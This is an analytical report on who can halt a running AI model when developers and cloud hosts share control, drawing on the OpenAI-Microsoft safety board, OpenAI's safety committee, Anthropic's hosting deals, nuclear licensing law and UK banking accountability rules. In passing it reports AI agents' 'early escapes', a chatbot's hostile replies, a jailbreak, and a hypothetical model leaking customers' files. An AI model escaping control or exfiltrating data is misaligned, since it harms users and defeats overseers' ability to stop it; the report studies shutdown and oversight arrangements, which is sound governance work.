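If the first denial was an honest mistake, Microsoft's spokesman did not know whose model Bing had been running more than a year earlier. A company that has to look up which model its product uses will struggle to halt that model quickly. OpenAI had similar trouble in July 2026, when it took days to find every version of its own research model.

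Microsoft had other warnings before it launched the new Bing. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on its support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). Fortune could not verify the exchange, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was using an early version of GPT-4. OpenAI also warned Microsoft that the early model could give inaccurate or bizarre answers in Bing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Microsoft went ahead, and its Bing preview ran the early model for five weeks before OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, according to GeekWire.

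The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* points out that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 further on human feedback when Microsoft launched Bing Chat, but that Bing Chat used a different version. A developer's tests of its own version may therefore reveal little about its partner's.

Nobody has publicly explained why the Indian test bypassed the board. Microsoft's staff may have thought a small trial did not count as a release, or that their own review was enough. OpenAI's reported warning suggests it knew of a problem and left the decision to Microsoft, which would be close to diffusion of responsibility. But OpenAI may have lacked the contractual power to refuse.

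### What OpenAI's directors knew

A joint review can also falsely reassure people who do not check what it covered. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Courthouse News, she said Altman had once told the directors that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the Deployment Safety Board, when only one had. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a similar account from the *New Yorker*, in which another director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had not approved the most controversial features.

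At first, the directors also did not know about the test in India. Microsoft ran it without the joint board's approval, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Windows Central. The *Journal* added that OpenAI's independent directors heard about it from an employee, after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

McCauley and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so they have an interest in showing that he misled them. Still, Toner's method of asking to see the documents would work for anyone who depends on a partner's review.

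### Does the board still exist?

The public record does not settle who decides. OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract in April 2026, at least the third change since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the companies announced that Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. The rights would cover models built after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human can), "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not specify the guardrails or who would decide whether they were appropriate.

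The April amendment made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI offer all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) did not mention the Deployment Safety Board or say who could halt a model, and the full contract is not public. OpenAI's restructuring agreement with California does not mention the board either. Neither company appears to have announced whether the board has closed or still meets.

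Even if the joint OpenAI and Microsoft board survives, it covers less than it used to, because it could not decide alone what happens to a model that OpenAI also sells through other clouds.

### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI has a separate Safety and Security Committee, and Microsoft is not a member. According to The Decoder, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body in September 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. A year later, the committee became part of the agreement under which the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure. OpenAI's nonprofit now controls a for-profit company, and the committee belongs to the nonprofit.

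The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the for-profit company to give the committee, by contract, "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The for-profit company's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety. Kolter may attend their meetings, but he sits only on the nonprofit's board.

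On 28 October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she would not object to OpenAI's recapitalization (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the committee overseeing OpenAI's safety and security practices would keep that authority.

In May 2026 Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested model delays twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, called this encouraging but listed several gaps. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public. The members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own. It is also unclear whether anyone told them about the agents'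 early escapes before the attack on Hugging Face.

An approval right works better for a launch than for an emergency. Until the committee decides, a model that needs its approval for launch should stay unreleased, but a model that is already running keeps running. The power to require safety measures probably covers withdrawing a model, but somebody would first have to tell the committee about the problem, possibly outside working hours.

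The California agreement is between the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit, and it does not mention Microsoft. Under that agreement, the committee's approval right comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit company. If the committee orders OpenAI to halt a model that Microsoft is already running in one of its own products, OpenAI must stop its own service, but Microsoft runs the model under a separate licence. The October 2025 announcement indicated that Microsoft's rights extended to model weights and the code for running them, so Microsoft may not need OpenAI's help to keep the model running.

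OpenAI could ask Microsoft to stop running a model. The contract might oblige Microsoft to agree, but outsiders cannot tell. Microsoft would have a strong practical reason to comply, because it would take much of the blame if it kept running a model that OpenAI had called unsafe. That reason is weaker when the danger is disputed. The committee has more power before OpenAI hands a model over, if the licence lets OpenAI withhold it.

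### Anthropic and its three partners

Anthropic has divided its business among several hosts, which also compete with it. The table draws on announcements by Anthropic and its partners, and on court papers that the *New York Times* reported on in March 2025. Some of these terms may have changed since.

| Partner | Money | Formal say in Anthropic | Who runs Claude for the partner's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
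| Amazon | At least $13 billion invested | Minority stake without a board seat, as of 2024 | Amazon |
| Google | A 14% stake in early 2025 | No votes, board seats or observers, as of early 2025 | Google |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion pledged in November 2025; Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing | None announced | Anthropic, when the service began |

The last column matters most for halting a model. According to Amazon's Bedrock documentation, Amazon's staff operate the accounts that run each developer's models, and developers cannot access those accounts. Anthropic would therefore need Amazon to halt Claude on Bedrock. By contrast, when Microsoft began selling Claude, Anthropic's documentation said that the models ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure and that Microsoft handled access and billing, so Anthropic could have closed that channel itself.

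The partners' announcements are mostly about money, chips and computing capacity. The partners have not described a joint safety board or a joint procedure for halting a model. The arrangements can evidently work when nobody resists, because Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for everyone within five hours of the government's written order. That case does not show what would happen if Anthropic wanted to halt a profitable model and one of its hosts thought the danger was exaggerated.

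The dispute over Fable 5 began with the opposite disagreement, when Amazon was worried and Anthropic was not. A joint board might have let the two companies settle how serious the jailbreak was before Amazon's chief executive took the matter to the White House. But if Amazon had helped approve Fable 5, raising the alarm would have meant admitting its own mistake, so a partner that reviews a model separately is freer to object.

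### What an agreement would have to settle

Suppose a developer's model runs in the developer's own chatbot and in a partner's office software. The partner's engineers see the model sending customers' files to strangers. The developer's engineers look at the same evidence but suspect a fault in the partner's software.

Neither a right to review releases nor an ordinary cloud contract that lets the host suspend an account settles who may halt the model while it is running. To settle that, the partners' agreement would have to name a post at each company, staffed at all hours, and list the events that require the person on duty to act. It would also have to define "the model" broadly enough to include early test versions like the one in India, and each company would need a list of the products in which each version runs.

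If both partners must agree to halt a model, the more reluctant one has a veto. But if either can shut it down everywhere, a partner that also competes with the other can take its rival's main product offline on weak evidence. The companies could let each partner halt the model in its own products immediately, and require the other to follow within a few hours unless it gives written reasons for refusing. They would still need someone to settle disputes over refusals, and a rule about whether the model stays off in the meantime.

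The host's engineers have to tell the developer about a safety problem, and the developer has to tell every other host that sells the same model. OpenAI's safety committee would also need to know, as would customers whose files have leaked. The agreement between the host and the developer should let the engineers halt the model before notifying any of them.

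## How does nuclear safety law make one party responsible?

Nuclear safety law makes one company, the holder of the operating licence, responsible for the safety of the whole power station, even though many organisations are involved in running it. One company designs the reactor, others supply parts and fuel, contractors do much of the maintenance, and several public bodies supervise the work. By contrast, an AI developer and its cloud host can sign a contract that doesn't say who halts a model.

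The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety standards that governments can adopt. Principle 1 of its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) gives "prime responsibility for safety" to whoever is responsible for the facility or activity that creates the radiation risk. A licensee keeps this responsibility for the facility's lifetime and cannot delegate it. Designers, manufacturers and contractors also have duties, and regulators must set and enforce standards, but the licensee remains responsible. Article 9 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a 1994 treaty, requires each member country to ensure that prime responsibility rests with the licence holder and to take steps to see that the holder meets it.

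The party with prime responsibility for nuclear safety is not the only one responsible. An IAEA advisory group says nuclear safety depends on a strong licensee, a strong regulator and strong outside stakeholders.

### A licensee that is able to act

The rule would achieve little if the responsible company lacked the means to run the station safely. Article 7 of the Convention requires countries to ban operating a nuclear installation without a licence, and Article 11 requires enough money and qualified staff throughout the installation's life. Under the IAEA's principles, the licensee must also train people, write procedures for all conditions and verify the quality of the design, even if another company produced it.

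In Britain, nuclear licences apply to sites. According to the UK Government's *UK 9th national report* under the Convention, two companies hold the site licences for all the country's nuclear power stations. Anyone who notices a fault at a station can easily find out which company has to deal with it.

Giving up its licence does not usually free a company from responsibility for safety, either. *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*, an IAEA guide, advises that a licensee that loses its permission to operate should normally keep its prime responsibility. A stopped reactor still contains hot fuel that somebody has to cool and guard.

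### A generator fails on Monday

An American reactor's licence includes technical specifications that set its operating limits. They list the safety equipment the reactor needs and how long it may run without each item. If the licensee cannot meet a limit, federal rules require it to shut the reactor down or follow the remedy that the specifications allow.

Suppose a reactor has two emergency diesel generators to power its cooling pumps if the outside electricity supply fails. At noon on Monday, one of them fails a routine test while the reactor is running normally and the outside supply is working. Under the standard specifications that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes for Westinghouse-designed reactors, the licensee then has the following deadlines.

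| Deadline | What the licensee must have done |
|---|---|
| Monday, 1 p.m. | Checked the outside power lines, and then again every eight hours |
| Tuesday, noon | Shown that the second generator does not have the same fault |
| Thursday, noon | Repaired the first generator |
| Thursday, 6 p.m., if the repair is late | Stopped the nuclear reaction |
| Friday, midnight, if the repair is late | Cooled the reactor to cold shutdown |

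If both generators fail, the licensee has two hours to restore one before the countdown to shutdown begins. Some stations have permission to take longer, up to 14 days, when only one generator fails. A licensee can also ask the NRC not to enforce a deadline when a shutdown would do more harm than good.

The loss of a safeguard triggers the requirement to shut down, so nobody has to show that the reactor is dangerous. Engineers set the limits before any particular repair put money at stake, so a manager does not have to weigh the risk against a day's electricity sales. Most of the AI triggers in company policies and statutes instead require someone to find evidence of a dangerous capability or of harm first.

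The limits can be wrong for an emergency their designers did not foresee. American rules therefore let a licensee depart from its licence when it must act immediately to protect the public, provided a licensed senior operator approves.

### The regulator's own power

Under the Convention, a country must be able to suspend, modify or revoke a licence. Article 8 also requires an effective separation between the regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania to shut down at once after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

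A regulator can also back down from ordering a shutdown. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse station in Ohio by 31 December so inspectors could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the regulator had agreed to wait largely to spare the owner money. The owner's prime responsibility for safety did not prevent the delay, because the owner wanted to keep the reactor running and the regulator let it.

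### Sending the bill to the operator

Treaties also direct compensation claims to the operator, an approach lawyers call channelling. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator alone is liable to outsiders for nuclear damage, even if it was not at fault, and must carry insurance or other financial security. Victims do not have to prove whether a valve maker or a maintenance firm caused the accident. The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, which the UK Government published in 2025, builds on both treaties to increase the money available.

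In the United States, other companies can be legally liable, but the result is similar because insurance and a pool funded by reactor owners pay the claims, up to roughly $16 billion per accident.

Channelling changes the volunteer's dilemma by giving one company much more to lose from an accident, and so a stronger reason to act even if others could. But suppliers have less to lose and therefore less reason to raise the alarm. Channelling also depends on the operator being able to pay, and the operator at Fukushima could not.

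### Seawater at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck north-eastern Japan, and the three running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station shut down automatically. A tsunami then destroyed most of the power supply, including the power for cooling. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) puts the start of core damage in reactor 1 at about 6.50 that evening. The trouble over authority came after the shutdown, when people had to decide how to cool the fuel.

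The station belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Around noon on 12 March its manager, Masao Yoshida, ordered preparations to pump seawater into reactor 1. The company's president approved, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*. Pumping began at 7.04 p.m. Soon afterwards Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO official stationed at the prime minister's office, phoned Yoshida and told him to stop because the politicians were still discussing it. TEPCO's headquarters backed the instruction. Yoshida later testified that he quietly told the man in charge of the pumps to keep going whatever he heard next, then loudly ordered a stop so that headquarters would hear it over the video link. Pumping continued, although TEPCO at first told the public that it had stopped for 55 minutes. The company corrected this in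 late May.

Yoshida was best placed to judge the reactor's condition and had the company president's approval, but he still had to deceive his superiors to carry on. His defiance may have made little difference to the reactor. The core had already been melting for a day, and TEPCO's later analysis suggested that much of the water had leaked into other pipes before reaching the core.

This clash was unusual. The government inquiry's chapter *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* found that Yoshida had usually already decided to do what the prime minister's office was advising. When his decisions conflicted with that advice, as they did on several occasions, TEPCO gave weight to the advice. Takekuro had gone to the office to explain the state of the reactors and ended up relaying opinions on how to run them.

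### Blurred roles

The Diet's commission on the Fukushima accident concluded that the boundaries between the parties' responsibilities were ambiguous. Under the emergency plan, the station was to report to TEPCO's headquarters, headquarters to the nuclear regulator, and the regulator to the prime minister's office. When information failed to arrive, the office contacted headquarters and the station directly. Prime Minister Naoto Kan flew to the site, which took up the time of the staff dealing with the accident. On 15 March the government set up a joint response team at TEPCO's headquarters, but the team had no legal authority.

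The commission found that TEPCO's headquarters passed on the wishes of the prime minister's office instead of supporting the station. The office's intervention also "set the stage for TEPCO to effectively abdicate responsibility". Once the office was talking to TEPCO directly, officials in the agencies that were supposed to collect information felt less responsible for doing so and became passive. This is closer to diffusion of responsibility than anything on record from the AI incidents of 2026, but the officials were also coping with a national disaster, and the commission questioned them only afterwards.

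In the years before the tsunami, neither TEPCO nor the regulator took full responsibility for fixing known weaknesses at the station. The regulator, which was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all the station's power and that TEPCO had not prepared for this. It also knew that the reactors needed strengthening against earthquakes, but left the work to TEPCO's initiative. The official deadline for checking the reactors was June 2009, but TEPCO privately moved its own to January 2016.

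Japan joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the 1990s, so it had formally accepted both the operator's prime responsibility and a separate regulator. But the commission found that Japanese law did not spell out the operator's responsibility for a nuclear disaster. It also described a regulator that treated the company's responsibility as a reason to hold back. AI regulators could do the same if governments follow the British Cabinet Office in leaving safeguards to developers.

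The commission recommended that the operator be responsible for the on-site response, including halting operations, and that national and local government be responsible for protecting people outside the site. In September 2012 Japan created a regulator separate from the department that promotes nuclear power, according to the ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident.

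Channelling simplified the claims, because Japanese law made TEPCO liable without limit and shielded the companies that had built the reactors. But TEPCO had to hold just 120 billion yen in financial security for the site, and compensation came to trillions of yen. The state had to lend TEPCO the money and took control of the company in 2012.

### Who would hold the licence for a hosted model?

Several people have proposed similar arrangements for AI, usually with the developer as the responsible party. In May 2023, Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license AI work above a certain capability level and be able to revoke the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models, with conditions including testing and incident reporting. *Frontier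 AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) discusses licensing as an option for the most capable models.

Cristian Trout makes the closest comparison between AI and nuclear law in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He argues that developers of frontier models should be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and legally required to insure against that liability. Insurers would then have a reason to study the risks and check on developers. Fukushima is a reason to set the compulsory cover high, because exclusive liability leaves victims with nobody else to claim from.

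These proposals deal mainly with who may build a model and who pays after a disaster, and much less with who must switch off a copy running on someone else's servers. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified alongside Altman, preferred regulating particular uses of AI, which would put more of the burden on deployers.

Each candidate is weak on at least one of the nuclear tests of competence, money and control. The developer knows the model best, can retrain it and can often compare misbehaviour across customers. But it may not control every copy, as with the Anthropic models that Amazon runs on Bedrock.

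**The operator of the servers** looks most like the owner of a power station, since it has the buildings and can switch off the machines. But a company that only rents out machines may not know which model is running on them, and could hardly verify its design. A host that runs a model itself and sells its output, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models, is a stronger candidate for the responsible party.

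**The deployer** chooses the task and gives the AI system the passwords. The furniture retailer is the only party that knows how many chairs it needs, but it has neither the expertise to assess a frontier model nor the money to pay for a catastrophe. Deployers are also far too numerous for a regulator to inspect each one as it would a power station.

The developer is the best choice of responsible party for a model sold as a service, if its licence requires it to be able to close every channel through which the service runs. Deployers would stay responsible for what their agents can reach. A company like Microsoft that runs a model under its own rights would need its own licence for that service. More than one party would still be responsible, but each would answer for something it can stop.

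Operating limits may be easier to apply to AI than licences. A developer's limits could require a working monitor for its agents and an up-to-date list of every running copy. If the monitor failed, the developer would have, say, two hours to repair it before having to stop the agents. OpenAI already does something similar for research, where jobs lose access to the models if its Control Room breaks down.

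The limits would be harder to justify than a reactor's. Engineers know how fast fuel heats up without cooling, but nobody can calculate how long an agent can safely run unmonitored. Early limits would be partly arbitrary, so developers would reasonably want a way to change them.

### Copies, shared controls and missing licences

A nuclear licence works partly because a reactor stays in one place. The same AI model can run in a dozen data centres, and a new copy can start in minutes. Licensing the service instead of the building solves part of this problem, much as one British company can be responsible for several power stations. But the licensee must then know where every copy is running, and OpenAI did not know this in July 2026.

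A developer could be made responsible for stopping an AI system even if it shares the controls with a cloud host. Nuclear licensees depend on contractors but remain responsible because they control what contractors do on the site. A regulator could require any developer selling through a cloud company to have a contract that obliges the host to carry out the developer's halt orders within a set time, and regular drills that show the host can do so. Large hosts might refuse these terms from a small developer, but they would have less room to bargain if the law required every host to accept them.

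Neither American nor EU law requires a licence to train or run a general-purpose model. Under the IAEA's principles, operating without authorisation does not free anyone from responsibility for safety. A legislature could likewise make developers responsible without licensing them, but regulators would lose the chance to check developers' competence and finances beforehand and would have no licence to suspend.

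Released weights are the hardest case because, on the IAEA's reasoning, anyone who runs a downloaded copy is responsible for that activity, but many of those people will be anonymous, unable to pay or in another country. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem with orphan sources, which are lost, stolen or abandoned radioactive objects. The IAEA makes governments responsible for controlling these when no other organisation is. But a government that can collect a lost capsule of caesium cannot collect a file that thousands of people have copied. A licence for such a model would therefore have to require the developer to show, before release, that the weights would be safe in the hands of people whom nobody can order to stop.

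## Does naming an accountable executive change what firms do?

Making one company responsible for a system, as nuclear law does, doesn't settle who inside the company has to act. That seems to have been unclear at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. British financial regulation addresses this problem by assigning each important responsibility to a named person. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) has covered banks since March 2016 and most other financial firms since the end of 2019.

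### From the financial crisis to a named manager

After the 2008 financial crisis and the scandals that followed, a parliamentary commission investigated British banking. Hickman (2022) recounts in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* that every witness agreed bank culture had to change. The commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that no one is accountable unless responsibility rests with an individual.

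Two regulators run the resulting regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the main components. People in the most senior roles, such as the chief executive and the head of finance, each have a statement of responsibilities listing what they answer for. The firm must also draw up a map of its whole management showing that every responsibility has an owner. Before anyone takes up one of these roles, the firm must judge them fit for it and a regulator must approve the appointment. The firm alone vets less senior staff who could still do serious damage, and it repeats the vetting every year.

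The regulators can punish a senior manager if they prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it. Parliament first passed a version that required managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped that requirement in 2016.

The part of the duty about stopping a breach matters most for AI. A manager who knows a system is breaking the rules and can halt it would struggle to defend leaving it on. But the duty applies only to breaches of financial rules, so it would not cover a dangerous system that broke none of them.

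### The weekend TSB changed computers

TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, used to rent its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a new system that its technology subsidiary, SABIS, would design, build and operate. SABIS hired other suppliers to help. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for the move and for the bank's relationship with SABIS. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB.

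TSB first planned to move in November 2017. When the work fell behind, Abarca played a key part in postponing the move, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023). Some services that moved early had problems, but he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could cope with the rest. Eight weeks before the new date, the way SABIS managed its own suppliers still didn't meet TSB's outsourcing policy, according to a passage of the notice quoted by The Stack.

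On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the system was ready, citing confirmations it had received or expected from its most important suppliers. Some of these confirmations stated, with caveats, what the suppliers hoped to do, and some tests were unfinished. Abarca told colleagues in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its confirmation, but the board never saw the letter.

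TSB made the move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* (2023). The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled.

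The PRA fined Abarca for relying on SABIS's letter without checking whether SABIS had critically assessed what its suppliers told it. It did not fine him for the mistakes of those suppliers, to whom he could not give orders. The PRA added that its outsourcing rules apply even when a supplier belongs to the same corporate group as the firm.

The same reasoning would apply to a bank that rents an AI model. The bank's manager could not simply accept the developer's assurance that it can shut the model down in an emergency. The manager would need evidence, such as the result of a drill, and would have to know whether the developer depends on a cloud host to carry out the shutdown. This makes ignorance a weaker excuse. But the duty gives the manager no power over the developer and does not make anyone at the developer answer to the PRA.

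The TSB case also shows that naming an accountable executive does not guarantee a good decision. Abarca's responsibilities were in writing, and he had already helped to delay the move once. We cannot tell from one case whether TSB would have moved even earlier without a named manager.

### What managers report and what the records show

Most of the favourable evidence on the regime consists of opinions. The PRA collected the following results for its 2020 evaluation.

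| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of senior managers and firms | 94% of managers and 96% of firms saw better behaviour in the industry | They were answering their own regulator |
| Survey of PRA supervisors | About 70% said the regime helped them hold individuals to account | They were judging their own tool |
| Banking Standards Board survey of bank staff | 58% in 2016 and 66% in 2019 agreed that senior leaders take responsibility | No comparison group, and the range of staff surveyed grew |
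| Bonuses | Firms cut someone's bonus after nearly 400 serious events from 2014 to 2018 | No sign that the regime made cuts larger or more frequent |
| Disciplinary reports to the PRA | 16 about senior managers in about four and a half years | Few reports could mean good conduct or poor reporting |
| Applications for senior roles | The PRA had never formally rejected one | Firms can withdraw weak candidates first, and withdrew 98 in a year |

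The PRA itself warned against reading too much into a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the PRA surveyed fewer than a tenth of the 1,500 or so firms it supervises, but 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500. The more serious problem is that the survey recorded what managers were willing to tell the PRA, which a larger sample would not have changed. An earlier FCA review had a similar weakness because it relied on interviews that the FCA did not check against documents, according to Worksmart's *FCA's SMCR Stocktake Report*.

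The staff survey is more persuasive, because an independent body ran it and employees have less reason to flatter their bosses. But an eight-point rise is modest, and banks were under pressure to improve for many other reasons.

Enforcement has been rare. Between the start of 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and the cases it finished mostly concerned older standards. The fine on Abarca, seven years after the regime began, was the PRA's first for breaking the conduct rules that apply only to senior managers, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023). The low number of cases could mean that the threat of enforcement deters misconduct or that managers have little to fear. Banks joined the regime almost four years before most smaller financial firms, so comparing the two groups could have helped to distinguish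 these explanations, but the PRA's evaluation did not include that comparison.

There is better evidence that the regime changed how regulators and firms deal with each other. In its letters to firms after important meetings, the PRA increasingly asks which senior manager will deal with each risk. Some firms also reported better handovers between executives. A regulator that knows whom to call can save hours in an emergency, even if that person is no more conscientious than before.

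### Halving the burden

The British government proposed simplifying the regime in July 2025 and published its decisions in April 2026. The government and both regulators want to halve the administrative burden while keeping individuals accountable. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) describes plans to remove the annual vetting of less senior staff from statute and to let firms fill some senior roles by notifying a regulator instead of waiting for approval. Parliament would also repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities, leaving the regulators to write their own.

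These changes need a new law. The King's Speech of May 2026, which lists the government's planned legislation, included a bill to make them, according to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026). The regulators made smaller changes in April under their existing powers.

Most of the 58 responses to the consultation supported the reforms, but many came from firms and trade associations that would save money. They complained that the annual certificate had become a formality, and that they had to update statements of responsibilities for temporary changes such as holiday cover. Some warned that cutting too many senior roles could leave gaps in accountability, especially in groups that span several countries. A risk is easier to overlook when no particular executive is responsible for it.

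### Who answers for a bank's AI?

The regime has no senior role specifically for AI. An existing manager is accountable for it, often the chief operations officer, whose responsibilities include the firm's technology. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026, did not recommend a new senior role, and nobody who responded to it wanted to change the accountability model, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026).

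Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports that the review considered the regime robust where AI supports human decisions, but thought greater autonomy could make it harder to identify who is responsible. The review suggested clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps.

In its January report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for waiting to see what happened. It urged the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how well senior managers must understand the AI they oversee, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). It also complained about slow progress in bringing a major cloud and AI provider under the regulators' direct oversight, as Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial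 services* notes. Such oversight would reach some of the suppliers that a bank's managers have no authority over.

Suppose a bank's AI agent starts freezing innocent customers' cards on a Friday evening. The chief operations officer can disconnect the agent without asking the model's developer. Reasonable steps would probably include having someone on duty who can do this, and a tested way to handle fraud alerts without the agent. If the bank has no such fallback, disconnecting the agent may let real fraud through, and the officer could face questions about that too. The duty therefore mostly affects what the bank does before an emergency, when it still has time to build the fallback.

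In practice, firms may spread the responsibility more widely. A commercial guide to the rules (GLACIS, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of firms had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but most divided the job among three or more people or bodies. If several people at the bank can each disconnect the agent but none has to, responsibility is still diffused, which is the problem the regime was supposed to solve.

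### A name, a date, a number and a stop

AI developers have no equivalent regime. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required them to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to make members of their executive management, such as the head of research, responsible for managing systemic risks and responding to serious incidents. This resembles a statement of responsibilities, but no regulator approves the executives, and fines under the AI Act fall on the company.

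Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for whether a company has really given someone the power to stop a system. To pass, the company must name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, and provide a number outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation. A company that has done neither should admit it.

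"Our safety leadership can pause deployments when appropriate" would fail on every count. A developer would pass if it could write that Helen Marsh, its head of research operations, had been able to end any agent test since 1 March; that staff had referred fourteen alerts to her and she had stopped three tests; and that an outside evaluator had watched her shut down every copy of an agent in four minutes. The shutdown drill is the most useful part. OpenAI might have learned from one how hard it would be to find every version of its own research model.

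The proposal also requires a record of who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided, made before anyone acts on a consequential decision. The public would see a summary, but objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could speak freely. Each agent would have a named owner and an expiry date, after which it would stop unless someone renewed it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want an independent team inside each developer, paid from a shared industry fund. One member, who would not report to the chief executive, could block a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a set capability level. Developers could publish the names and records now, but giving an outsider the power to stop them would require a contract, and eventually a law.

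### Paperwork and scapegoats

Managers who expect to defend themselves later have an incentive to document everything, whether or not it makes anyone safer, and the British certificates did become a formality. But the government is trying to cut that paperwork without abolishing personal accountability, so the two can be separated. Some of the paperwork is also necessary. The PRA relied on Abarca's written responsibilities to show that managing the relationship with SABIS was his job. If a regulator had no such document, managers could again claim that everyone had decided together.

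Fear of blame can distort decisions as well as records. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing very sick patients. An AI executive who would be blamed for an attack, but not for a needless shutdown, might switch off a useful model at every alarm. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers judge whether the executive considered the evidence and answered objections, even if the decision turned out badly. The British standard of reasonable steps is similar. However, a reviewer who already knows about the disaster may find it hard to be fair.

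A more serious danger is that a company names someone who has no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A safety officer whom the chief executive can overrule would be convenient to blame for a model that the chief executive wanted to keep running. Publishing who can overrule whom, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, would make it harder to shift blame this way, and recording who overrides a warning would put the blame on the person who made the decision. Neither measure helps if a cloud host controls the servers, unless a contract obliges the host to follow the named person's orders.

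Personal liability may also discourage good candidates. Some firms told the Treasury that it deterred people from abroad, particularly Americans. Most firms in the PRA's survey had no trouble hiring the people they needed, but some found it harder to recruit from technology and digital services, where an AI company would look for candidates.

Naming one executive may also make colleagues less vigilant. An engineer who sees a strange alert might assume that the executive has seen it too. The British regime partly guards against this by imposing basic conduct rules on nearly all staff and leaving the board responsible for the firm as a whole. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line without being punished. An AI developer could likewise let any engineer pause a test and require the named executive to decide whether it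 restarts. The executive would need a deputy for nights and holidays. British firms may cover an unexpected vacancy in a senior role for up to twelve weeks without a regulator's approval, but an AI agent can do a great deal of damage in one night if nobody is on call.

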